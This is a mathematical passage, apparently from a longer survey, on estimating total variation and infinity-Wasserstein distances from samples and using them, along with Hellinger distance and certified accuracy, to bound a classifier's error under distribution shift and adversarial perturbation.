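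Better estimators exist, but they reduce the number of samples needed only modestly. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (2014) reports that learning an unknown distribution over k symbols to a fixed accuracy takes a number of samples proportional to k. Estimating the distance between two unknown distributions takes a number proportional to k/ln k, a result the paper credits to Valiant and Valiant. (Both results use the full-sum convention, which does not affect these growth rates.) The factor ln k is about 7 for 1,000 symbols and about 69 for inputs with 100 yes-or-no features. Such inputs still require on the order of 10^28 samples.

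Even this saving requires looking at both distributions together. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) considers the easier case where Q is known. Any method that first estimates P without regard to Q, then computes the distance, has a worst-case mean squared error of at least order k/n, which is no better than plugging in the raw frequencies. The difficulty comes from the kink in |P(z) − Q(z)| where the two probabilities are equal, because fluctuations in either direction add to the sum there instead of cancelling. The optimal estimators correct for this, which requires identifying the symbols near the kink.

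### Lower bounds from a trained discriminator

For continuous inputs, developers can train a discriminator, a classifier that guesses whether an input came from P or Q. The limit of ½(1 + TV) on telling two equally likely sources apart applies to it too, so every discriminator gives a lower bound:

TV(P, Q) ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short proof of the bound in this form. The accuracy must be measured on inputs that the discriminator did not see in training, since it could have memorized the training inputs.

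The measured accuracy also has a small sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 1,000 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. If a discriminator is right on 60% of 1,000 held-out inputs, then with at least 95% confidence its true accuracy is at least 55.7%, and the TV is at least 0.11 rather than the 0.20 calculated from the measured accuracy.

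*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops bounds of this kind from any score with a cutoff, using binomial quantiles. Each bound exceeds the true TV with probability no greater than a chosen level. A score bins inputs, so a poor score can hide most of a shift.

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that estimating the TV from a discriminator gives a value that is too low by exactly twice the gap between the discriminator's error and the lowest possible error. A discriminator that is 5 percentage points less accurate than the best one underestimates the TV by 0.10. The lowest possible error is usually unknown, so an accuracy near 50% may mean that P and Q are close or that the discriminator is weak.

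A guarantee on the classifier's error needs an upper bound on TV, but for continuous inputs, samples alone can't give a useful one without some assumption, such as smooth densities. For example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide this range into a trillion pairs of neighbouring intervals of equal width. For each pair, toss a coin to choose one of the two intervals, and move all of the pair's probability into it. The resulting distribution Q has a TV of 0.5 from P. Without knowing the tosses, however, we can't distinguish a sample of 1,000 inputs from Q from a sample from P unless two inputs fall in the same pair, and the chance of that is about one in two million. W∞ is at most a trillionth in this example, because each pair is a trillionth wide and no probability has to leave its pair.

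### How quickly a sample approaches its distribution in W∞

W∞ doesn't require shared points, so a sample can be close in W∞ to the continuous distribution it came from. By the triangle inequality, the W∞ distance between two samples differs from the W∞ distance between P and Q by at most the sum of the samples' distances from their own distributions. How fast those distances shrink with sample size depends on the dimension and the shape of the density.

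In *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2018) consider a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is at least λ everywhere.

1. W∞ is the largest gap between the quantiles of the sample and those of the distribution.
2. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. The largest gap is t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²), the same expression as in Hoeffding's inequality.
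3. The cumulative function rises with a slope of at least λ, so a vertical gap of t corresponds to a horizontal gap of at most t/λ.

With 1,000 inputs and a density of at least 0.5, W∞ is at most 0.043/0.5, or 0.086, with 95% probability.

García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, prove that the infinity-Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of n samples and the true distribution shrinks at a rate of (ln n)^(3/4)/n^(1/2) for inputs with d = 2 coordinates and (ln n/n)^(1/d) when d is 3 or more. They also show that no faster rate is possible in general. The inputs must fill a bounded, connected region with a reasonably regular boundary, and their density must lie between two positive constants throughout it. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (2026) restates these rates together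 with (ln n/n)^(1/2) for d = 1, and bounds the probability of failure by a constant over n².

The 1/d in the exponent comes from the spacing between the inputs. If n inputs are spread evenly through a cube of volume 1, each occupies a volume of about 1/n, and a cube of that volume has a side of n^(−1/d). The logarithm accounts for the emptiest regions, which determine the longest move. The table omits the rates' constant factors, so only the change along each row is meaningful.

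| Coordinates | Rate at n = 1,000 | Rate at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.0072 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 784 (a 28×28 image) | 0.994 | 0.986 |

For the image, a thousand times more data reduces the rate by less than 1%, and halving it would take roughly 2^784 times as much. Real images don't fill the cube of possible pixel values. This might make the true rate better, but it also means they fail the theorem's assumption about the density. Liu and colleagues cite rates by Weed and Bach that depend on the dimension of the distribution rather than the number of coordinates, but these are for Wasserstein distances of finite order.

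The lower limit on the density matters even in one dimension. Liu and colleagues prove that if the density falls to zero at a single point x₀, in proportion to |x − x₀|^k, the rate slows to (ln n/n)^(1/(2(k+1))). The region within distance r of x₀ has probability of order r^(k+1), and a sampling fluctuation of order n^(−1/2) may have to cross it, so r must be large enough for r^(k+1) to match n^(−1/2). Ignoring logarithms, halving W∞ takes 4 times as much data when the density stays away from zero, 16 times as much when k = 1 and 64 times as much when k = 2.

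### When the support has a gap

If the density is zero over a whole interval, with probability on both sides, W∞ between the sample and the distribution does not converge to 0 as the sample grows. Suppose half of the probability is at 0 and half is at 10, and a sample of 1,000 contains 510 zeros and 490 tens. Turning the distribution into the sample means moving 1% of the probability from 10 to 0, so W∞ is 10, although TV is 0.01. W∞ would still be 10 if the split were 501 to 499.

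W∞ is 0 only if the split is exact, which has a probability of about 2.5% for a sample of 1,000 and 0.08% for a sample of a million. More data therefore makes the estimate more likely to be wrong by the full width of the gap. Liu and colleagues give a continuous version, in which the probability is spread evenly over the first and last thirds of an interval and any imbalance makes W∞ at least a third of the interval's length.

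Data for classifiers can easily have gaps, for example between photographs of different kinds of object. Labels create an even wider gap. If a source is half spam, a sample with 510 spam messages out of 1,000 is at an infinite W∞ distance from it. Comparing the inputs separately for each label removes the gap between labels, but not the gaps within a label.

Long tails are also a problem, because a distribution with unbounded support lies outside every W∞ ball of finite radius around a sample (Luo, Wang and Liu, 2026, *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis*). The normal distribution is an example, since for any radius, some of its probability lies farther than that from every sampled point.

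### Taking the radius from the threat model

There are two reasons to put an ambiguity set around a data set. One is that the sample only approximates P. The radius then covers sampling error, and Kuhn and colleagues describe how it can shrink to zero as data accumulate. The other is that an adversary will alter the inputs. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that the radius should then stay fixed, because collecting more data does not weaken the adversary.

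W∞ is badly suited to the first purpose, because a radius large enough to cover sampling error would have to span any gap in the data, and an adversary with that radius could turn one kind of object into another. The second purpose doesn't require estimating W∞, because the radius ε comes from the threat model, which specifies what the adversary can do, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

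The adversarial error at radius ε, which stands in for the worst error over the W∞ ball around P, still has to be estimated. It is an average over clean inputs of a quantity that is 1 if some perturbation within ε makes the classifier wrong and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is also an average of 0s and 1s, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to both, regardless of the dimension or any gaps in the data. If a method certifies 620 of 1,000 test inputs, the certified accuracy on P is 62%, give or take 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 test inputs the margin is 1.4 points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 inputs.

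The test inputs must be independent draws from P, and the developer must fix the classifier before looking at them. If the developer instead chooses the best of 20 classifiers on the same 1,000 inputs, the margin widens to 5.8 points for the intervals to hold for all 20 at once. Reporting many radii does not widen the margin. Each test input has a largest radius at which its certificate holds, and the curve of certified accuracy against ε is the distribution of these radii, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band of 4.3 points around the whole curve.

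Hoeffding's inequality also gives a wider margin than necessary when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues list a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the variance, and for an error rate of 2% it gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 inputs. Exact binomial intervals give a similar improvement without assuming the rate in advance.

Adversarial error is also hard to estimate because developers usually can't check every perturbation of an image. They run an attack instead, which can underestimate the error because it may miss a perturbation that works. Certification can overestimate the error because it may fail to certify an input for which no perturbation works. Suppose an attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 test inputs and a method certifies 620, leaving 80 undecided. The adversarial error on these inputs is between 30% and 38%. Allowing for sampling, the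 adversarial error on P is between 25.7% and 42.3% with 95% confidence. More test inputs would narrow the sampling margins but would not resolve the undecided 8%.

### Finite-sample theorems from 2026

A confidence interval applies to a classifier the developer has already fixed. Training poses a harder problem because it uses the data to choose among many classifiers.

Birrell and Shen bound the difference between the lowest worst-case loss that any candidate classifier achieves on a sample of n and the lowest on the true distribution. For losses between 0 and β, the difference reaches 2D_n + a, in either direction, with probability at most exp(−2na²/β²). D_n measures how varied the candidate classifiers are, and it tends to 0 as n grows under suitable conditions. The theorem covers the hard limit, where the adversary may move each input by at most ε and cannot change its label, as well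 as softer versions that penalize moves beyond ε. It also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a limited rate as the input moves. Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the theorem applies to smoother training losses and not directly to adversarial error.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the lowest risk that any classifier can reach against an adversary who is penalized for each move. They prove two central limit theorems, under which the value computed from a sample of size n is approximately normally distributed with a spread of order n^(−1/2). In the first, the distribution is centred on the average value over samples of size n, so the estimate may be biased. In the second, it is centred on the true value of a smoothed problem, in which random noise is added to the inputs. Both theorems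 require a dual optimization problem to have a unique solution. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness when the inputs of each class have a density and a connected support, except in a degenerate case.

Their cost of moving an input must be continuous and strictly convex and must grow faster than distance, like (d/ε)^p for p above 1. This excludes the hard limit that corresponds to W∞, and they give an example of why. Three classes, each with probability 1/3, are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical changes, and ε is 1. The adversary can move all three classes to (0, 0), so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third class starts slightly further left, the adversary can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. An arbitrarily small error in the data can therefore change the lowest risk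 by 1/3. The example concerns the best risk over all classifiers, so it does not affect a Hoeffding interval for one fixed classifier.

Kim and Kwon also show that the excess risk of a classifier that is optimal for the sample is at most a constant times the ordinary Wasserstein distance W₁ between the sample and the true distribution. Given a finite third moment, the average of this bound falls at a rate of n^(−1/d) for d of 3 or more. High dimension therefore makes it harder to choose the best of all possible classifiers, but not to test a given one.

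Luo and colleagues show that a W∞ ambiguity set around a sample can be useful even if it does not contain the true distribution. They study principal component analysis, which looks for a low-dimensional subspace that loses as little of the data as possible. The loss is the squared distance r² from a centred input to its projection. In a W∞ ball of radius ρ, the worst case replaces r² with (r + ρ)² for every sampled input, which adds 2ρr + ρ². If ρ is at least a certain multiple of n^(−1/2), this addition offsets the sample's tendency to understate the loss, so with high probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss for all subspaces at once. The result assumes only that the distribution has a finite fourth moment.

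The constant in front of n^(−1/2) is very large. For a standard normal distribution in 10 dimensions, reduced to 5, the formula at 95% confidence gives a radius of about 170 with a million samples, whereas a typical input is about 3 from the centre. The bound is nontrivial only above roughly 6 billion samples. The proof also does not apply to classifiers, because it relies on each move adding a known amount to a squared loss. Moving an input by ρ adds nothing to a classifier's error unless the input crosses a decision boundary.

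## Bounding a classifier's error with total variation

A classifier's error is the probability of an event, namely the set M of all input-label pairs on which its answer differs from the label. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, so the gap for M can't exceed it:

|Q(M) − P(M)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If a classifier has a clean error of 3%, its error is at most 5% on every distribution within a TV distance of 0.02 of the clean distribution. The proof uses no property of the classifier, so the bound holds for a lookup table as well as a neural network.

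### When the bound is exact

The change in error is the sum of Q(z) − P(z) over the points of M, so points where P and Q agree don't affect it. The error rises by the full TV exactly when M contains every surplus point and no deficit point, and falls by the full TV exactly when M contains every deficit point and no surplus point.

In shift B, the error rises by the full TV, from 0 to 0.02, because the only surplus is the 0.02 at 12, which the classifier wrongly flags, and the only deficit is at 0, which it correctly passes. In shift A, the surplus points are 1, 3 and 5, but the classifier errs only at 5, so the error is 0.2 while the bound is 1. In shift C, the error is 0.22 and the bound is also 1.

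For some shifts, no classifier attains the bound, because the classifier's answer for each input is correct under one of the possible labels. Suppose every input is the same message, with half of the copies labeled "spam" and half "not spam". An adversary replaces them all with another message and leaves the labels unchanged. TV is 1, yet every classifier that answers with one of these labels has an error of 50% before and after the attack.

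### Losses other than right and wrong

Developers often score a classifier with a loss that has intermediate values, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct label. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, its mean also changes by at most TV:

1. The mean loss equals the area under a curve that shows, for each level u from 0 to 1, the probability that the loss exceeds u.
2. "The loss exceeds u" is an event, so the height of the curve changes by at most TV at every u.
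3. The interval from 0 to 1 has length 1, so the area also changes by at most TV.

For a loss between 0 and B, the same argument gives a bound of B × TV.

Many classifiers are trained with the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit. Moving 2% of the probability to an input with a loss of 100 can add 2 to the mean, and an input with a loss of 1,000 would add 20. *Contextures* (2025) replaces the upper limit with a limit on the moments of the loss. In a simple case of its lemma, the mean square of the loss under Q is s². Markov's inequality then limits the probability of a loss above u to s²/u². The mean loss can rise by at most the area under the smaller of s²/u² and TV, which is 2s√TV, or 0.28s for a TV of 0.02. The developer would still need a reason to believe that the mean square loss stays within s² under the adversary's inputs.

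### The worst distribution in a TV ball

Adding TV to the mean loss ignores how the losses vary across inputs. Kuhn and colleagues give the exact worst case over all distributions within a TV of r from P:

worst mean loss = r × (highest possible loss) + (1 − r) × (mean loss over the worst share 1 − r of P)

Statisticians call the second mean the conditional value-at-risk at level 1 − r. The formula describes an adversary who moves the share r of the probability with the lowest loss to the point of highest loss.

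*Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) uses a series of swaps to prove the mirror case, the lowest mean over a finite set. For the highest mean, one kind of swap moves any surplus that Q has elsewhere to the worst point. The other applies when Q takes probability from one point while a point with a lower loss still has some, and it takes that probability from the lower-loss point instead. Neither swap increases TV or reduces the mean loss, and when no swap remains, Q is the distribution in the formula.

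The four inputs in the earlier example have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under P, and the TV is 0.2. Suppose their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and some input with zero probability under P has a loss of 1.

| Distribution or bound | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| P | 0.24 |
| Q in the example | 0.30 |
| Worst distribution within TV 0.2, using only P's inputs | 0.34 |
| Worst distribution within TV 0.2, using any input | 0.42 |
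| Mean under P plus TV | 0.44 |

The adversary takes 0.2 of the probability from input 0, which removes 0.02 from the mean loss. Moving that probability to the input with a loss of 1 adds 0.2, while moving it to input 3 instead adds 0.12.

For plain classification error, the lowest-loss share consists of correct answers, which add nothing to the mean. The worst-case error is therefore the clean error plus r, capped at 1. A developer who knows only the clean error and r can't get a tighter bound.

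In the restricted version, Q may use only points that already have probability under P, and the worst-case error jumps once the classifier makes any errors on P. The restricted worst case is 0 for every r if the classifier is right on every point of P, but if it errs on one input in a million, the adversary can move all of the share r there and raise the worst case to r plus one in a million. Testing on a finite sample can miss this jump. A classifier that gets all of 1,000 test inputs right has a restricted worst case of 0 on that sample, but at 95% confidence its clean error could be as high as 0.3%, and the restricted worst case on P would then be r + 0.003.

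Shift B lies outside the restricted set because no clean input equals 12. The restriction suits shifts that change how often clean inputs occur, but an adversary who can write new inputs need not follow it.

### Why small changes to every input make the bound empty

When TV is 1, the bound allows an error of 1 regardless of the clean error. Moving inputs slightly can produce a TV of 1, as in shift A, and TV can be very close to 1 even when clean and altered inputs overlap.

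Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness uniform between 0 and 1, and an adversary brightens it by 0.01. The clean and shifted distributions overlap on 99% of their range, so TV is 0.01. If the image instead has 784 independent pixels of this kind and the adversary brightens each by 0.01, the overlap shrinks to 0.99^784, or about 0.0004, and TV rises to about 0.9996. Each pixel changes as little as before, but the bound now permits almost any error.

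The bound is useful when an adversary can change only a limited share of inputs. If only 2% of messages come from senders outside a company, an attacker among them can raise the filter's error by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the attacker writes.

### Comparing answers instead of inputs

A developer can replace each input with the classifier's answer to it and compute TV between the resulting distributions of answer-label pairs. By the data processing inequality, this TV is no larger than the TV between the original distributions. It still bounds the change in error, because M, the event that the classifier is wrong, depends only on the answer and the label.

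In shift A, the classifier flags none of the inputs under P and 20% under Q, while every label is "harmless". The TV between the two distributions of answer-label pairs is 0.2, which equals the change in error. For shift C, this TV is 0.22. If brightening the 784 pixels changes none of the answers, the TV is 0.

This smaller number holds for one classifier and one shift, so it doesn't limit the error a different attack could cause. Computing it also requires the labels of the shifted inputs, and a developer who has those labels could count the classifier's mistakes directly.

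The TV between the distributions of a classifier's answers before and after an attack doesn't bound the change in its error, because it ignores the labels. Suppose half of all messages are spam and a filter classifies every message correctly. An adversary then alters the messages so that the filter passes all the spam and flags everything else. The filter still flags half of the messages, so the TV is 0, but its error has risen from 0 to 1.

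### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

TV limits how much a shift can change a classifier's error, but it doesn't show whether the error rises or falls. If the clean error is 10%, the error after a shift with a TV of 0.05 can be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, examine this problem for tabular prior-fitted networks, which read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without further training. They want an alarm that goes off when, and only when, a shift lowers accuracy.

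Their analysis starts from a formula for the drop in accuracy:

accuracy under P − accuracy under Q = the mean over P of (Q(z)/P(z) − 1) × loss(z)

The loss is 1 on M, the region of inputs the classifier gets wrong, and 0 elsewhere, so the expected loss is the probability of M. Moving probability into M lowers accuracy, moving it out raises accuracy, and moving it among correctly classified points has no effect. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two shifts of equal TV, one into M and one out of it.

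The formula assumes that Q gives no probability to points outside the support of P. Shift B breaks this assumption, so the formula returns a drop of 0 instead of 0.02. Summing Q(z) − P(z) over M avoids the problem.

The effects of real shifts vary widely across the 14 data sets in their experiments. On Adult Income, where the task is to predict who has a high income, accuracy is 9.4 percentage points higher on the shifted data than on the clean data. The shifted group consists of women, fewer of whom have high incomes, so answering "low income" is right more often. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest, accuracy falls by 83.5 points. Two tests that compare inputs without using labels, D-MMD and H-divergence, detected a shift in almost every trial on both data sets.

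The alarm that Nguyen and colleagues propose briefly retrains the network's last layers to contradict its original answers on the new inputs while staying correct on a set of labelled clean examples. This is easier when the new inputs are unlike the clean ones, so an unusually low loss on the clean examples triggers the alarm. The alarm did not go off on Adult Income, and it detected the shift in Covertype. On Bank Marketing, it gave a false alarm in at least 98% of trials, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, less than the 4.8 points that the study counts as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues explain that their alarm, too, responds to movement outside the region of mistakes, and they exclude adversarial inputs from its scope.

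### A factor of two

Nguyen and colleagues also use their formula to show that accuracy changes by at most 2 × TV. They define TV with the half-sum convention, under which the factor of two is unnecessary because accuracy changes by at most TV. For shift B, their bound is 0.04, twice the true change. Once TV reaches 0.5, their bound is at least 1 and no longer restricts the change in accuracy.

The factor enters when their proof replaces the sum of |Q(z) − P(z)| over M with the sum over all points. The larger sum counts each piece of moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A small change to the proof removes the factor. Since P and Q both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't affect the difference between its means. With ½ subtracted, the loss is never more than ½ from 0, so

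|change in error| = |Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) × (loss(z) − ½)| ≤ ½ Σ |Q(z) − P(z)| = TV(P, Q)

Shift B attains this bound, so no constant below 1 would work. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) discusses the general principle that a formula for a divergence becomes tighter when it uses the fact that both distributions sum to 1, an effect that is especially large for TV.

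Nguyen and colleagues' condition for equality in the bound of 2 × TV is that P and Q differ only inside M and that the difference has the same sign throughout M. But P and Q both sum to 1, so Q can't exceed P somewhere in M without falling below it elsewhere. The condition therefore holds only when P and Q are identical and both sides of the bound are 0. Part of the looseness that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to TV comes from the constant 2, but their argument about harmful and benign shifts doesn't depend on that constant.

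### Certificates from the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the error with a different distance, which lets them use the variance of the loss as well as its mean. The Hellinger distance is

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))²)

Like TV, the Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no point in common. Weber and colleagues treat √P, √Q and the loss multiplied by √P as three vectors. The matrix of their inner products can't have a negative determinant, which limits how far the mean loss under Q can be from the mean under P. The technique comes from quantum chemistry and requires an upper limit on the loss, but no knowledge of the classifier's internals.

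For a clean error e and a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, their bound on the error under Q is

e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e. The formula has a simple geometric form. If e = sin²α and 1 − ρ² = cos θ, the bound is sin²(α + θ). When e is above 0, an adversary can attain it by increasing the probability of all mistakes by one factor and reducing that of all correct answers by another, so the bound is exact.

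At a Hellinger distance of 0.1, TV can be as large as 0.141. The table compares the Hellinger bound with the bound from adding this TV to the clean error.

| Clean error | Hellinger bound at ρ = 0.1 | Clean error plus largest TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 15.1% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 24.1% |

The Hellinger distance gives a better bound here because it increases more when probability is added to rare events than to common ones, and mistakes are rare when the clean error is low. If TV is the known quantity, TV gives the better bound. A TV of 0.02 allows a Hellinger distance of up to √0.02, or 0.141. With a clean error of 1%, the Hellinger bound is then 8.8%, while the TV bound is 3%.

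A developer who has only a sample must also allow for error in the estimated mean and variance. Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the mean and a similar inequality for the variance, and their certificates hold with 99% probability. They computed certificates for networks as large as EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and described them as the first non-trivial certificates at that scale. They also tested language models on restaurant reviews and on pairs of sentences.

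To compare the certificates with real errors, they generated 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in the reviews. The observed errors stayed within the certified limits by a clear margin. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the certificates also cover many shifts that do more than alter the mix of classes.

The certificates were much closer to the observed error in a test with coloured digits. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and the test data swaps the colours. A classifier that relies on colour is perfect on the training data and fails on the swapped data. The shifted distribution mixes a share γ of the training data with a share 1 − γ of the swapped data. If the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong, its error is 1 − γ, which is also the value the Hellinger formula gives. TV gives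 the same value because the two data sets have no image in common. The bounds fit well here because the shift moves probability only onto images that the classifier gets wrong.

Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger certificate with two certificates based on Wasserstein distances. The data came from two normal distributions in the plane, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift moved every input by the same vector. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, because they depend on how sharply a network's output or its gradient can change. The Hellinger certificate depends only on the mean and variance of the loss, so network size hardly affected it.

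This comparison favours the Hellinger distance because the two distributions overlap heavily. Moving every input by 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same move would give a Hellinger distance of almost 1, while the Wasserstein distance would still be 1 unit of length. For shift A, the Hellinger distance is exactly 1, and the certificate allows an error of 100%, just as the TV bound does.

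## Bounding a classifier's error with the infinity-Wasserstein distance

For shift A, the TV bound allows an error of 1, although the true error is 0.2. The W∞ bound is exact here, because the highest error over all distributions within W∞ distance ε of P equals the adversarial error at radius ε.

The same is true of any loss. Let loss_ε(z) be the highest loss at any point within distance ε of z. Then

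the highest mean loss over all Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε = the mean over P of loss_ε(z)

Points with different labels are still infinitely far apart, so only the inputs move.

### Proof on a finite set

With finitely many points, the proof has two short parts.

1. Some Q in the ball has a mean loss equal to the right-hand side. For each z, let ψ(z) be a point within ε of z where the loss is highest, and move all of P(z) to ψ(z). No probability moves farther than ε, so the resulting Q is within W∞ distance ε of P. Its mean loss is Σ P(z) loss(ψ(z)), which is the mean of loss_ε(z).
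2. No Q in the ball has a higher mean loss. Take any such Q and a coupling π with no move longer than ε. The mean loss under Q is Σ π(z, z′) loss(z′). Wherever π(z, z′) is positive, z′ is within ε of z, so loss(z′) is at most loss_ε(z). The amounts that leave each z add up to P(z), so the mean loss is at most Σ P(z) loss_ε(z).

The first part also shows that an adversary gains nothing by moving inputs at random, since moving each input to its worst point causes at least as much error as any random rule.

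The example classifier wrongly flags every value of 4.5 or more. At a radius of 1, the input at 4 can reach 5, but the inputs at 2 and 0 can reach only 3 and 1, respectively. The highest error in the ball is therefore 0.2, which shift A attains. The adversarial error is 0 for radii below 0.5, then rises to 0.2 at 0.5, to 0.5 at 2.5 and to 1 at 4.5.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the second part with a penalty instead. They subtract λ from the mean loss for each unit of probability that the adversary moves farther than ε. Distributions in the W∞ ball incur no penalty, so the largest penalized mean loss an adversary can achieve is an upper bound on the mean loss in the ball. As λ grows, moves farther than ε stop increasing the penalized loss, and the bound falls to the mean of loss_ε(z). For a loss between 0 and 1, λ = 1 is already enough.

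### Conditions on continuous spaces

With infinitely many possible inputs, the loss within ε of an input may get arbitrarily close to an upper limit without reaching it, and then there may be no worst distribution. Kuhn and colleagues rule this out by requiring the set of possible inputs to be compact (closed and bounded, for vectors of numbers) and the loss to be upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. Classification error takes only the values 0 and 1, so some point within ε always attains the highest value. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, therefore state the identity for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

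The rule ψ must also be measurable, since otherwise the shifted distribution has no well-defined probabilities. Pydi and Jog point out that loss_ε itself is not always measurable, and when it isn't, its mean over P is undefined. They avoid the problem by defining the adversarial risk as the highest mean loss that any random rule that moves inputs by at most ε can produce. Under the conditions of Kuhn and colleagues, a standard selection theorem guarantees that a measurable ψ exists. A classifier with continuous scores meets the semicontinuity condition if ties count as errors, a convention that Le and colleagues use.

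The second part of the proof needs a coupling with no move longer than ε, but the definition of W∞ may only give a sequence of couplings whose longest moves approach ε. Khim and Loh take a limit by claiming that, because the moves are bounded, some subsequence of them converges almost surely. This isn't true in general, since a sequence of independent coin tosses is bounded but has no such subsequence. Pydi and Jog avoid this gap by taking the limit of the couplings as distributions, which Prokhorov's theorem justifies.

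The connection between the two kinds of robustness predates these proofs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) traces the view that distributional robustness generalizes adversarial robustness to Sinha and co-authors and to Staib and Jegelka. Staib and Jegelka's 2017 workshop paper is titled *Distributionally robust deep learning as a generalization of adversarial training*.

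### Certified accuracy as a guarantee about distributions

An input counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε only if someone has proved that the classifier is right at every point within ε. The adversarial error is therefore at most 1 minus the certified accuracy, and the identity gives

accuracy on Q ≥ certified accuracy on P at radius ε, for every Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε

If the certified accuracy is 62%, the classifier is right at least 62% of the time on every distribution in the ball. A developer who estimates the 62% from a sample has to subtract a margin for sampling error. The guarantee holds whatever caused the shift, so it also covers images from a camera whose sensor slowly degrades, provided no image changes by more than ε.

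An attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. Many attacks search for the point with the highest cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Le and colleagues cite a result by Robey and others that this point can be correctly classified even when a misclassified point is within reach. Suppose there are three labels and the adversary can reach two points. At the first point, the correct label has probability 0.34 and the others have 0.33 each, so the classifier is right and the cross-entropy is 1.08. At the second, the correct label has probability 0.49 and a wrong one has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first point and misses the error at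 the second.

### Certifying a single input

One way to certify an input uses the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier gives each label a score and answers with the label that scores highest. The margin m of an input is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose also that the difference between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. After a move of at most ε, the margin is at least m − Lε, so the classifier is right at every point within ε if

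m > Lε

If L is known only for the individual scores, the difference between two scores can change twice as fast, and the test becomes m > 2Lε.

In the running example, suppose the classifier gives "harmless" a score of 4.5 − x and "harmful" a score of 0. Then L is 1, and the margins at 0, 2 and 4 are 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5. At a radius of 1, the test certifies the inputs at 0 and 2 but not the one at 4. Certified accuracy is 0.8, which equals one minus the adversarial error of 0.2.

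The test is also nearly exact for any linear classifier with two labels. Let the labels be +1 and −1 and the score be θ·x + b, so that the classifier is right when the score has the same sign as the label y. Khim and Loh show that the lowest value of y(θ·x + b) within distance ε is

y(θ·x + b) − ε‖θ‖_q

The value of q depends on the metric. If distance is the largest change to any pixel, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights. If distance is Euclidean, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of θ. For an image with 784 pixels, weights of ±0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the required margin is 0.246 under the largest-change metric but only 0.009 under the Euclidean metric, because the Euclidean radius limits the combined change to all the pixels.

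For a neural network, L is harder to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L, but it can be far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if no input direction is stretched by a factor of 2 at every layer. The test then certifies few of the safe inputs. For networks with two labels, Khim and Loh instead imagine an adversary who can choose a different perturbation for each path from the input to the output. A real adversary has to use the same perturbation on every path, so the imaginary one is at least as strong. A network that is still right against the imaginary adversary is therefore right at every point within ε of the input.

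### One long move and an average budget

The W∞ bound is loose for shift B. Only 2% of the probability moves, but W∞ is 8, and every clean input is within 8 of a value that the classifier wrongly flags. The bound on the error is therefore 1, while the true error is 0.02.

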